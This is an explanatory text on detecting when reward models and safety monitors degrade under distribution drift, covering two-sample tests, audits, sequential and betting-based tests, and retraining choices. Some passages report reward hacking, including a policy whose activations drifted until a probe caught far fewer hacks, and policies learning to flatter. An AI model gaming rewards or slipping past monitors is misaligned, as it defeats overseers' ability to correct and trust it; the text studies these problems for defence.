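An upgrade to the monitored model happens on a known date, so the developer can rerun every labelled test that day. Users, attackers and raters change without notice. To catch those changes, the developer can compare new inputs with old ones or pay people to label a sample of recent cases. Comparing inputs requires no labels, so the developer can do it every day, but it only shows that the data have changed, and the developer mainly needs to know whether the reward model or monitor has become less accurate.

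### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly come from the same distribution. For text, developers can run it on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent each text. One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares how similar examples are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. For m old examples u and n new examples v, the estimate is

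MMD² = Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(uᵢ, vⱼ) / (mn),

where the first two sums leave out i = j. The similarity k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²/σ) is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets what counts as distant.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the old examples are 0 and 0.5, the new ones are 2 and 2.5, and σ = 1. The two examples in each set have a similarity of 0.78, and the average similarity across the sets is 0.04, so MMD² is about 1.49. If the two sets came from the same distribution, MMD² would average 0.

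A permutation test shows whether a value is too large to be chance:

1. Compute MMD² for the real old and new sets.
2. Pool all the examples, shuffle them, deal them out into two sets of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are, say, 999 shuffled values.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

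If 12 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.013. Four examples can be split into pairs in only three ways, so even the large MMD² above would be no evidence of drift.

Another approach is to train a domain classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones. The developer trains it on half the data and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guessing. With 100 test examples, it must get at least 59 right to pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, but with 2,000 it needs only about 52%. If 10% of the new prompts are of a new kind and the rest look like the old ones, even the best possible classifier gets only 55% right on average, so it would usually miss the change with 100 test examples and detect it with 2,000.

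Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such methods on two collections of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. One method was to look only at the outputs of the image classifier already in use and test each output separately. The table shows the average share of the alterations that three of the methods detected in 5% tests:

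| New examples | Classifier's outputs | MMD on compressed images | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not tested | 67% |

A drift detector has its own tradeoff between bias and variance. The domain classifier was a deep network that had to learn what distinguishes new images from old, and it did badly with 100 examples or fewer. The test on the image classifier's outputs needs less data because it compares only ten numbers per image, but it misses any change that doesn't affect those numbers. A developer with few new examples could restrict a domain classifier the same way they would restrict a monitor, by training a penalised linear head on fixed embeddings.

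Changes that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the new images, the test on the classifier's outputs detected the change 25% of the time with 100 examples and 66% with 10,000.

### Changes in scores and disagreement

A monitor usually produces a single score, so testing its outputs for drift is simple. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes the share of old scores and the share of new scores below each possible value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The upgrades in Shire and Kim's experiment changed the scores of unchanged prompts, and a test like this could detect that change without new labels.

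A change in scores can be hard to interpret, however. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training run that penalised a policy whenever a probe flagged reward hacking (earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored). The policy never hacked the reward, so every alarm was false. Within 400 steps, the policy's activations had drifted and the alarms had almost stopped. The probe now caught only 48% of stored examples of reward hacking from earlier runs, down from 89%, even though the drop in false alarms made it look more accurate.

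This was a single run, but it shows why a developer should regularly run the monitor on a fixed set of known harmful examples. New traffic could not have revealed the problem, because it contained no hacks for the monitor to miss. However, a fixed set can't include attacks that nobody has seen yet.

Disagreement between two monitors gives slightly more information than one monitor's scores. If a probe and a guard model disagree on 12% of a random sample of prompts, one of them is wrong on each of those prompts, so their error rates sum to at least 12% and at least one monitor is wrong on 6% or more. If disagreement rises from 4% to 12%, the developer has good reason to label some of the disputed prompts. Agreement proves much less, because a new attack may fool both monitors.

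To find unusual answers, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each of the trained policy's answers lies from the starting policy's answers in the reward model's internal representation. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little. If the starting policy's answers are normally distributed in ten dimensions, only 1% of them have a squared distance above 23.2. A growing share of the trained policy's answers above that limit suggests that the policy has moved into a region where the reward model's scores are less reliable.

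How far a policy has moved doesn't by itself show whether its answers have become better or worse. A policy that has learned to check its arithmetic may have moved as far as one that has learned to flatter the reader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, criticises the KL divergence, the usual measure of this distance, for not distinguishing improvement from decline, and notes that severe overoptimisation often occurs even under strict limits on it.

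### Invisible drift and harmless drift

Every method so far computes its statistic from the inputs alone, since embeddings, scores and disagreements are all functions of the input x. If p(x) and the models stay the same, so do the distributions of these quantities, whatever happens to p(y | x). Suppose a company forbids some kinds of malware analysis that it used to allow, and users keep sending the same requests. The scores and the disagreements between models don't change, but the monitor is now wrong on every request for the newly forbidden analysis. None of these methods can detect this kind of concept drift, however much data they have.

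Tests on inputs also detect many harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects by camera angle, using angles from one half of the circle as old data and the other half as new. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes lean slightly differently. This difference had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

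People can misjudge which changes matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tested a network on images of digits that had been blurred, scribbled on or moved to one side. Moving the digit looks like the mildest change, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network. For reasoning tasks, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models can become less accurate when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or the format of the reasoning. It would be sensible to track these features separately.

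The amount of traffic makes the problem worse. With a million scores in each set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test treats a gap of 0.2 percentage points as significant, so a public holiday could set it off. But if harmful requests double from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the distribution of scores changes by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the test would need about 370 million scores in each set to detect that. Tests on all traffic are therefore likely to raise alarms over harmless changes in ordinary use while missing a new wave of attacks.

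Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether a change is harmful using few labels. The domain classifier ranks the new examples by how confident it is that they are new, and people label the ones at the top. If the deployed model is wrong on many of them, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the examples. The top-ranked examples are not a representative sample of the traffic, so the result is a warning rather than an estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

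### Predicting errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to detect only harmful drift, without new labels. A second model is trained to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on each input. This can be easier than predicting the label, for example if most errors come from one recognisable group of inputs.

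The second model doesn't have to predict the deployed model's errors accurately. The researchers use older labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, such that the actual error is small for at most 20% of the examples above it. They then track the share of new examples above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share has clearly risen. On their main datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the cut-off still picked out 40% to 90% of the large errors.

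They tested the method on US census data, training a classifier on each state's 2014 data and applying it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 examples after the change, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 1% of the harmful changes.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that examples with scores above the cut-off but small errors don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data. Missed drift is a greater danger for a monitor than false alarms. The second model predicts error from the input alone, so concept drift doesn't change its predictions, and a new attack that looks harmless to the monitor may look harmless to the second model too.

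### Auditing a random sample

Random audits avoid these problems. People label a random sample of recent cases, and the developer compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy at launch. An audit detects both input drift and concept drift, as long as the labellers apply the current rules.

The cost depends on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Suppose accuracy was p₀ at launch and has fallen to p₁. A one-sided 5% test detects the fall 80% of the time if the number of labels is

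n = ((1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))².

For a fall from 90% to 85%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357 = 0.794. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 250 labels. The test raises an alarm if measured accuracy is below about 87%. To detect a fall from 90% to 88%, the developer would need about 1,470 labels.

These figures hold only if the developer knows the original 90% exactly. If the 90% is estimated from a sample the same size as the audit, each sample needs about 540 labels. Labelling mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If 10% of the audit labels are wrong at random, a true fall from 90% to 85% looks like a fall from 82% to 78%, and detecting it takes about 600 labels. Paying two people to check each case may therefore add less to the total cost than expected, because more accurate labels reduce the number of cases needed.

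An audit of a reward model in use has to cover the policy's latest answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor could check every answer their policy wrote because they had an answer key, but most questions of preference have no key, so somebody has to read the answers.

Developers can run audits on a schedule or only when a test detects drift in the inputs. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes intervening only when input drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability, which avoids reacting to harmless change. But audits triggered only by input drift will miss pure concept drift, so at least some audits should be scheduled.

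### Finding rare harmful requests

A random audit gives little information about a monitor's false negative rate because almost all of the sample is benign. Suppose a monitor used to miss 10% of harmful requests and now misses 15%. Detecting this increase takes about 250 harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 2.5 million randomly chosen requests to find that many.

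The developer can remedy this by auditing a larger share of the requests that the monitor scores as suspicious. The developer then has to weight each audited request by 1/π, where π is the probability of selecting that request, so that the results describe the traffic rather than the audit sample.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its monitor flags only requests with scores in the top band. If 150 of the harmful requests score below that band, the monitor misses 15% of them.

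| Score | Requests | Harmful | Share audited | Requests audited | Harmful found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 20,000 | 850 | 10% | 2,000 | 85 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 100 | 5% | 9,000 | 5 |
| Low | 9,800,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 9,800 | usually 0 |

The audit covers 20,800 requests and finds about 90 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would find about two. The monitor missed five of those 90, which suggests a false negative rate of 5.6%. The correction counts each harmful request found in the high band as 10 and each one found in the middle band as 20, which raises the estimate to 100 missed out of 950, or 10.5%.

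The corrected figure is still too low because the audit found nothing in the low band. About one audit in 20 will find one harmful request there. That request counts as 1,000, which raises the estimated false negative rate to 56%. The corrected totals are right on average, but any single audit can be badly wrong.

Reporting the low band separately is therefore better. If an audit of n random cases finds no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Here the limit is 3/9,800, so the low band could contain up to 3,000 harmful requests, three times the actual number in all the traffic. To rule out more than 100, people would have to read about 294,000 low-scoring requests.

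A different model can help by choosing some of the low-scoring requests for the audit, since it may flag requests that the monitor would pass. The same correction applies, but π now depends on both models' scores.

### Asking raters about the same comparisons again

A developer can audit preferences by having people rate a fixed set of comparisons again. The pairs of answers stay the same, so input drift can't explain a change in the votes. If both the original raters and new ones take part, the developer can also separate changes in raters' opinions from changes in who the raters are.

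Suppose the original raters preferred the shorter answer in 60% of the pairs last year. This year the same people prefer it in 52%, and newly hired raters prefer it in 40%. Of the 20-point gap between the original raters last year and the new raters this year, 8 points come from the original raters judging differently and 12 come from the change in who is judging.

Asking the same people about the same pairs also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the original raters vote again on 1,000 pairs and reverse 190 of their votes. That 19% is within the range Keswani and colleagues found over two weeks, so the number of reversals alone is not evidence of drift. But suppose 135 of the reversals are from the shorter answer to the longer one and only 55 go the other way. If the raters were wavering at random, with no overall leaning, about 95 reversals would go each way, with a standard deviation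 of about 7. If the votes are independent, 135 is nearly six standard deviations above 95.

This split may not be even when people have a clear preference. Someone who prefers the shorter answer in most pairs has more chances to waver away from it than towards it. A developer can correct for this by asking the same questions twice within a few days and using those reversals as the baseline.

Raters should say whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better, because comparisons alone can miss a general rise in standards like the one on Chatbot Arena. The fixed set also goes out of date because its answers come from an old policy. Replacing a tenth of the pairs each quarter would keep the set relevant while leaving enough old pairs to compare.

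### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A developer who runs one every week for a year has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. After a few of these, people may stop taking the alarms seriously.

Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests limits false alarms but makes each test stricter. The weekly audit would need about 600 labels instead of 250 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in any given week. Each test also ignores labels from earlier weeks, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for months.

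Repeating an ordinary test each week on all the labels collected so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it as the data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%. The developer needs a test that remains valid however often they check the results.

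### A sequential test, step by step

The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose works as follows:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Choose a tolerance ε, which is the largest acceptable rise in the error rate, and an acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. Split δ into two parts, δ₁ and δ₂.
2. Label a sample from the period when the model worked well. Compute an upper limit U on the original error rate that is too low with probability at most δ₁.
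3. After each new labelled example, compute a lower limit L on the average error rate since monitoring began. The probability that any of these limits is ever too high must be at most δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L is above U + ε.

If the average error rate never rises more than ε above the original rate, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. A false alarm can happen only if U was too low or some value of L was too high, and the probabilities of these two events add up to at most δ. The guarantee holds for input drift and concept drift, sudden or gradual, as long as the examples are independent.

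Step 3 is the hard part. For a sample of t examples, the observed error rate minus √(ln(1/a) / (2t)) is a lower limit that is wrong with probability at most a, by Hoeffding's inequality. A simple way to make the limit hold at all times is to set a = δ₂ / (t(t + 1)) after t examples. The terms 1/(t(t + 1)) add up to 1 over all t, so the total probability of failure is at most δ₂.

Suppose δ is 5%, split equally, and the model got 10% of 1,000 reference examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit U of 14.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the developer raises an alarm when L exceeds 19.3%. If the error rate has risen to 30% from the start of monitoring, the alarm comes after about 740 labels. If it has risen only to 20%, the alarm takes about 290,000 labels, because 20% is barely above the alarm level. Increasing the reference sample to 10,000 labels lowers the alarm level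 to 16.4% and the wait in the 20% case to about 8,200 labels. A developer who plans to use this test should therefore collect a large reference sample before launch.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter limits that take advantage of low variance in the losses. In one of their simulations, the margin for 1,000 reference examples was about 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the simple version. The loss has to be bounded, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly would work but the logarithmic loss used to train reward models would not.

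The average in step 3 includes every label since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 20%. The average doesn't pass 15% until another 1,000 labels have arrived. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee to an average wait of at least 1/δ examples before a false alarm, so δ has to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach and shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the change raises the loss.

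### Adding labels from a language model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the delay by having another model label cases that people haven't checked. They don't assume that these labels are right. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

error rate by the model's labels on unchecked cases + (true error rate − error rate by the model's labels) on checked cases.

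Suppose a language model judges that the monitor is wrong on 8% of 15,000 unchecked cases. On 1,000 cases that people have also labelled, it judges that the monitor is wrong on 7%, but the true figure is 10%. The language model underestimates the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the language model judges poorly, in which case the method gives its judgments less weight. The estimate's variance is lower when the language model judges well.

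One test of the method used a small language model that answers questions. The test introduced harder questions after step 200, and the average error rate passed the acceptable level at step 280. Each step supplied one true label and 15 labels from another model. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With the other model's labels added, the alarm came earlier, between step 450 and step 509, depending on which model supplied them. GPT-4.1's labels gave the earliest alarm, cutting the delay from about 250 steps to 170.

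This is a modest saving for 15 extra labels at every step, and Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm by default. Rare harmful requests are a problem for this method too, because its correction relies on true labels from a random sample. If that sample contains no harmful requests, it can't show whether the language model recognises them.

### Betting that something has changed

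Conformal test martingales are often faster. The method gives each new labelled example a score for strangeness, such as the size of the model's error on it, and computes a p-value, the share of examples so far that are at least as strange. If the distribution hasn't changed, the p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that they will be small. After each example, a simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by

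1.5 − p.

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit, and the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1/100. If the model starts to make large errors and every p-value is 0.1, the gambler passes 100 units after 14 examples.

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that if the change comes before monitoring starts, the new examples all resemble each other, so evidence of a change never builds up. They add that if the change comes during monitoring, the new data gradually come to look normal and the evidence can shrink again. In their simulations, harmful and harmless slow drift produced similar results.

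Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address the false alarms from harmless input drift by weighting the old examples. If older users become twice as common, their past examples count about twice as much when the method computes a p-value. Drift that the weights can account for no longer earns the gambler anything. A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs, and comparing the two suggests a cause:

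| Gambler on weighted errors | Gambler on inputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | Input drift that the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input drift too severe for the weights |
| Alarm | No alarm | Concept drift |

The middle row is ambiguous, since input drift and concept drift can happen together, and the alarm could also come from badly estimated weights. (An early version of the paper left out a condition that its main theorem needs. The authors have since added it, and it holds automatically in the setting they tested.)

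Prinster and colleagues measured how long it took to detect sudden concept drift in datasets on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the betting methods took between 115 and 192 examples on average. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with its tolerance set to zero, took between 475 and 813. A team that audits 50 cases a week would wait about two to four weeks with the betting methods and 10 to 16 weeks with the other method.

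Much of this advantage disappeared when they relaxed the guarantee and limited only how often false alarms occur. The betting methods then took between 102 and 157 examples, and a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method that starts a new test at every step took between 111 and 193. The two approaches performed almost the same on the bicycle data. Starting a new test at every step requires much more computation as the data accumulate, but this matters little when people can label only a few hundred cases a month. The tolerance in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also lets the developer specify how large a fall in accuracy should trigger an alarm, which the betting methods don't allow directly.

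## Testing, retraining and changing model size after deployment

When an audit confirms that a reward model or monitor has become less accurate, the developer must decide whether to adjust it, retrain it or replace it with one of a different size. Each option requires comparing candidates, and when the data drift, the usual way of comparing them can lead the developer to choose the wrong one.

### Why a random split favours flexible models

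Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. The test examples then come from the same weeks as the training examples, so a model scores higher if it learns details that will soon be out of date.

Suppose attackers share a new template every week, and 20% of each week's attacks use it. (All figures here are invented.) A random split puts most of the examples of every template in the training set. A flexible monitor learns the templates and catches all the attacks that use them, plus 85% of the rest. A simpler monitor catches 50% of the template attacks and 88% of the rest. On the random test set, the flexible monitor catches 88% of attacks and the simpler one 80%. The next week, attackers switch to a template that neither monitor was trained on, and the flexible monitor catches only 40% of the attacks that use it. Its overall rate drops to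 76%, while the simpler monitor stays at 80%.

Friedman warns of the same flaw when penalties are chosen by cross-validation. But testing on later data doesn't always favour the smaller model. If only the inputs drift and the features the larger model has learned remain valid, as in Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, the larger model can score better on both tests.

### Testing on the next period

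The simplest remedy is to keep the data in time order. The developer trains each candidate on weeks 1 to 8, uses week 9 to choose the size and penalty, and tests the chosen model on week 10. Repeating the process with all the weeks moved forward by one shows whether the result depends on one unusual week. If labels take two weeks to arrive and deployment takes another week, the test should leave a three-week gap after the training data, because there will be the same gap when the model is deployed.

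For a reward model, the version of the policy that wrote the answers matters more than the date. The developer can train the reward model on comparisons of answers from earlier versions and test it on comparisons of answers from the latest one.

A test in time order covers only the kinds of change that happened during the period the data covers. Holding out whole sources, as in the leave-one-dataset-out tests of probes, shows how well a monitor detects a kind of attack that hasn't appeared yet. Developers should run both tests if they can, since a monitor can pass one and fail the other.

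### Three monitors over eight weeks

The next table shows invented results for three monitors of increasing capacity. The developer trained all three before week 1, and reviewers then labelled 200 prompts a week. The weekly columns give the number of prompts each monitor got wrong.

| Monitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | All weeks | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
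| Medium | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Large | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 8.2% | 16.5% |

The large monitor has the lowest error rate over the eight weeks and the highest in the last two. To see whether its recent decline could be chance, the developer can compare the monitors prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts that only the large monitor got wrong, c the number that only the medium one got wrong, and n the total. The difference in error rates and its standard error are

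D = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose that in the last two weeks the large monitor alone got b = 40 of n = 400 prompts wrong, and the small monitor alone got c = 20 wrong. The large monitor's error rate is then 5.0 points higher, with a standard error of 1.9, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. Treating the two error rates as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 2.4. The paired comparison is more precise because prompts that both monitors get wrong cancel out.

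Suppose b = 60 and c = 97 over all eight weeks. The large monitor then leads by 2.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8. That lead is statistically significant, but it comes from the early weeks, so it is a poor predictor of next week's results.

The small and medium monitors are too close in accuracy to rank. Suppose that, on the last 400 prompts, only the small one was wrong on 16 and only the medium one was wrong on 14. Their error rates differ by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. Establishing a difference that small would take about 11,500 labels, or more than a year of audits, and the data would drift in the meantime. The developer may as well pick the one that is cheaper to run or easier to retrain.

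### How much recent data to use

Looking at the last two weeks was a choice made after seeing the table, which is a good way to find patterns in noise. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a rule for choosing the window. To compare two models, it works as follows:

1. For every labelled case, compute the difference between the two models' losses.
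2. For each window of the last k periods, compute the average difference and a margin of error, which is a multiple of its standard error plus a small correction.
3. Compare each window's average with that of every shorter window, and subtract both margins from the gap. The largest excess, or zero if there is none, is the estimated error from using old data.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of margin and estimated error, and pick the model that does better on it.

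With more than two candidates, the method compares models in a knockout tournament, so choosing among ten takes nine comparisons. Han and colleagues prove that the estimated difference is as accurate as the best window allows, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Unlike Mazzetto and Upfal's test, theirs compares two fixed models, so model size doesn't affect its margins.

However, the rule is slow to discard old data. With the settings from the paper's experiments, each margin is about 2.4 standard errors. In the invented example, the large monitor is 6.5 points worse than the medium one in the latest week but 1.6 points better over the last seven. These results differ by 8.1 points, which is less than the two margins combined (8.8), so the rule treats the difference as noise, keeps seven weeks of data and picks the large monitor. With 800 labels a week and the same error rates, the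 margins halve, and the rule keeps at most four weeks and picks the medium monitor. A person reading the table would notice the steady decline sooner, but the rule doesn't use trends. Han and colleagues leave that to future work.

They tested the method on two real datasets. One task was to estimate what share of new machine-learning papers concerned deep learning, with only five validation papers a week for 200 weeks. The other was to predict the prices of 211,432 apartments sold in Dubai over 16 years, choosing each month among ten models. The table shows the average error with their rule and with fixed validation windows:

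| Validation window | Paper topics (× 1,000) | Apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The rule wasn't the best on either dataset, but it avoided the large errors that come from a badly chosen fixed window. A fixed window of 16 periods happened to do just as well on both. The test cases came from the same week or month as the newest validation data, so the results don't show how well the rule chooses a model for the following month.

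### Matching the response to the cause

Three error rates help show whether the trained part has the wrong capacity: the error on the training examples, on held-out examples from the same period, and on examples from the next period. If they are 2%, 9% and 10%, the model is overfitting, and a stronger penalty or more labels should help. If they are 9%, 10% and 18%, most of the problem is drift, and the model needs newer data. If they are 17%, 18% and 19%, the head may be too restricted or the backbone may lack the right features. But if careful reviewers disagree with the labels on 15% of cases, most of that error is label noise.

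The next table lists possible responses from quickest to slowest. The delays are rough estimates for a team that can label a few hundred cases a week.

| Finding | Response | New labels | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have moved, but their order is intact | Move the threshold | Few or none | Hours |
| The order is intact, but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate | About 100 | Days |
| An upgrade changed the activations | Retrain the head on stored texts | None for training | Hours to days |
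| Familiar inputs have become more common | Reweight old data and retrain | None for training | Hours to days |
| There are new attacks, or the rules have changed | Label new cases, then retrain the head | Dozens to thousands | Days to weeks |
| A retrained head still fails on the new cases | Fine-tune or replace the backbone | Often thousands | Weeks to months |

A developer can often reset a threshold without labels because nearly all traffic is benign. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the new threshold flags 1% of all prompts, the false positive rate must be between 0.9% and 1.0%. The developer should still rerun the monitor on known attacks.

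Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 5% of 10,000 training examples are in German, and German rises to 30% of traffic. Each German example then gets a weight of 6, and every other example gets 0.74. The effective sample size falls to about 4,300, so the head may need a stronger penalty.

A few new labels can help a lot, as when 32 deployment examples improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes. Replacing the backbone makes sense only if a head trained on the new cases still fails on other cases of the same kind. After replacing it, the developer has to retrain the head, set new thresholds and repeat every test.

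### Reweighting comparisons as the policy changes

During policy training, there are usually no new labels to correct the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those whose answers the current policy would be likely to write. If π_start is the policy that wrote the answers and π_now is the current one, the weight of a comparison is

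w = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)].

If both answers in a comparison have become twice as likely under the current policy, the comparison gets four times the weight. With unlimited data, training with these weights would find the reward model in the class that best fits the current policy's answers. As with other input drift, the weighting matters most when the class is too restricted to contain the true reward.

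The weights can become extreme because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of two 100-token answers becomes 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is the number of comparisons times e^(−s²). With s = 3, the 278,496 comparisons in the experiments would have an effective sample size of about 34. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound multiplies the capacity term by the largest weight, so extreme weights raise the bound most for a flexible reward model.

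They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in the language-model experiments. A weight of 17,000 becomes 1.01, and a comparison whose answers have become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. This removes nearly all the variance, but also nearly all the correction.

In the main experiment, a one-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise posts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers retrained the policy's own reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Averaged over three runs, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. Two retrainings increased the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes. In a single run with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

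Much of this gain probably didn't come from the weights. Standard training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Ackermann and colleagues also moved that reference point to the latest policy at each retraining. In single runs, moving the reference point without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. None of their comparisons retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

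Retraining more often made the results worse. The researchers suggest this was because each retraining also reset a network that estimates expected reward, leaving it inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples.

### Adapting to unlabelled answers

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also uses unlabelled answers. Its method, DIAL, adds a second head, the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to score the labelled old texts differently from the unlabelled new ones. Training then changes the backbone so that the critic can no longer separate the two, while the reward head keeps learning from the old comparisons. If this works, good answers from both sets end up close together in the backbone's representation, and the reward head can score both.

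The paper proves that the error on new data is at most

error on old data + K × W/2,

where W is the distance between the two sets of texts and K is how steeply the reward can change from one text to another. A smoother reward function therefore tolerates more input drift.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared it with training on the old labels alone:

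- **From English to Korean, Thai and Chinese.** Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.
- **From formal text to ordinary internet posts.** Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.
- **From ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset.** With 130,000 unlabelled examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.
- **From fragments of student essays to whole essays.** The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on labelled essays.

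They also used DIAL while training a policy to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. After each of 20 passes over 227 prompts, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs.

Making old and new texts look alike can also remove a real difference between them. Suppose half of the old answers were good, and 80% of the new ones are good because the policy has improved. If training makes the two sets match exactly, at least 30% of the new answers must be matched with old answers of the opposite quality. In an example from Wu and Choudhury, the model matches fruit in one task with vegetables in another and learns the wrong rule. Neither DIAL nor reweighting can detect that people's preferences have changed, because both rely on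 the old labels.

### How often to retrain

Developers publish little about how often they refresh reward models and monitors. Ackermann and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds, using a reward model to label pairs of new answers. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round updates the policy twice and the reward model once, and the reward model learns from comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one. Neither example gives other developers a rule for how often to refresh their own models.

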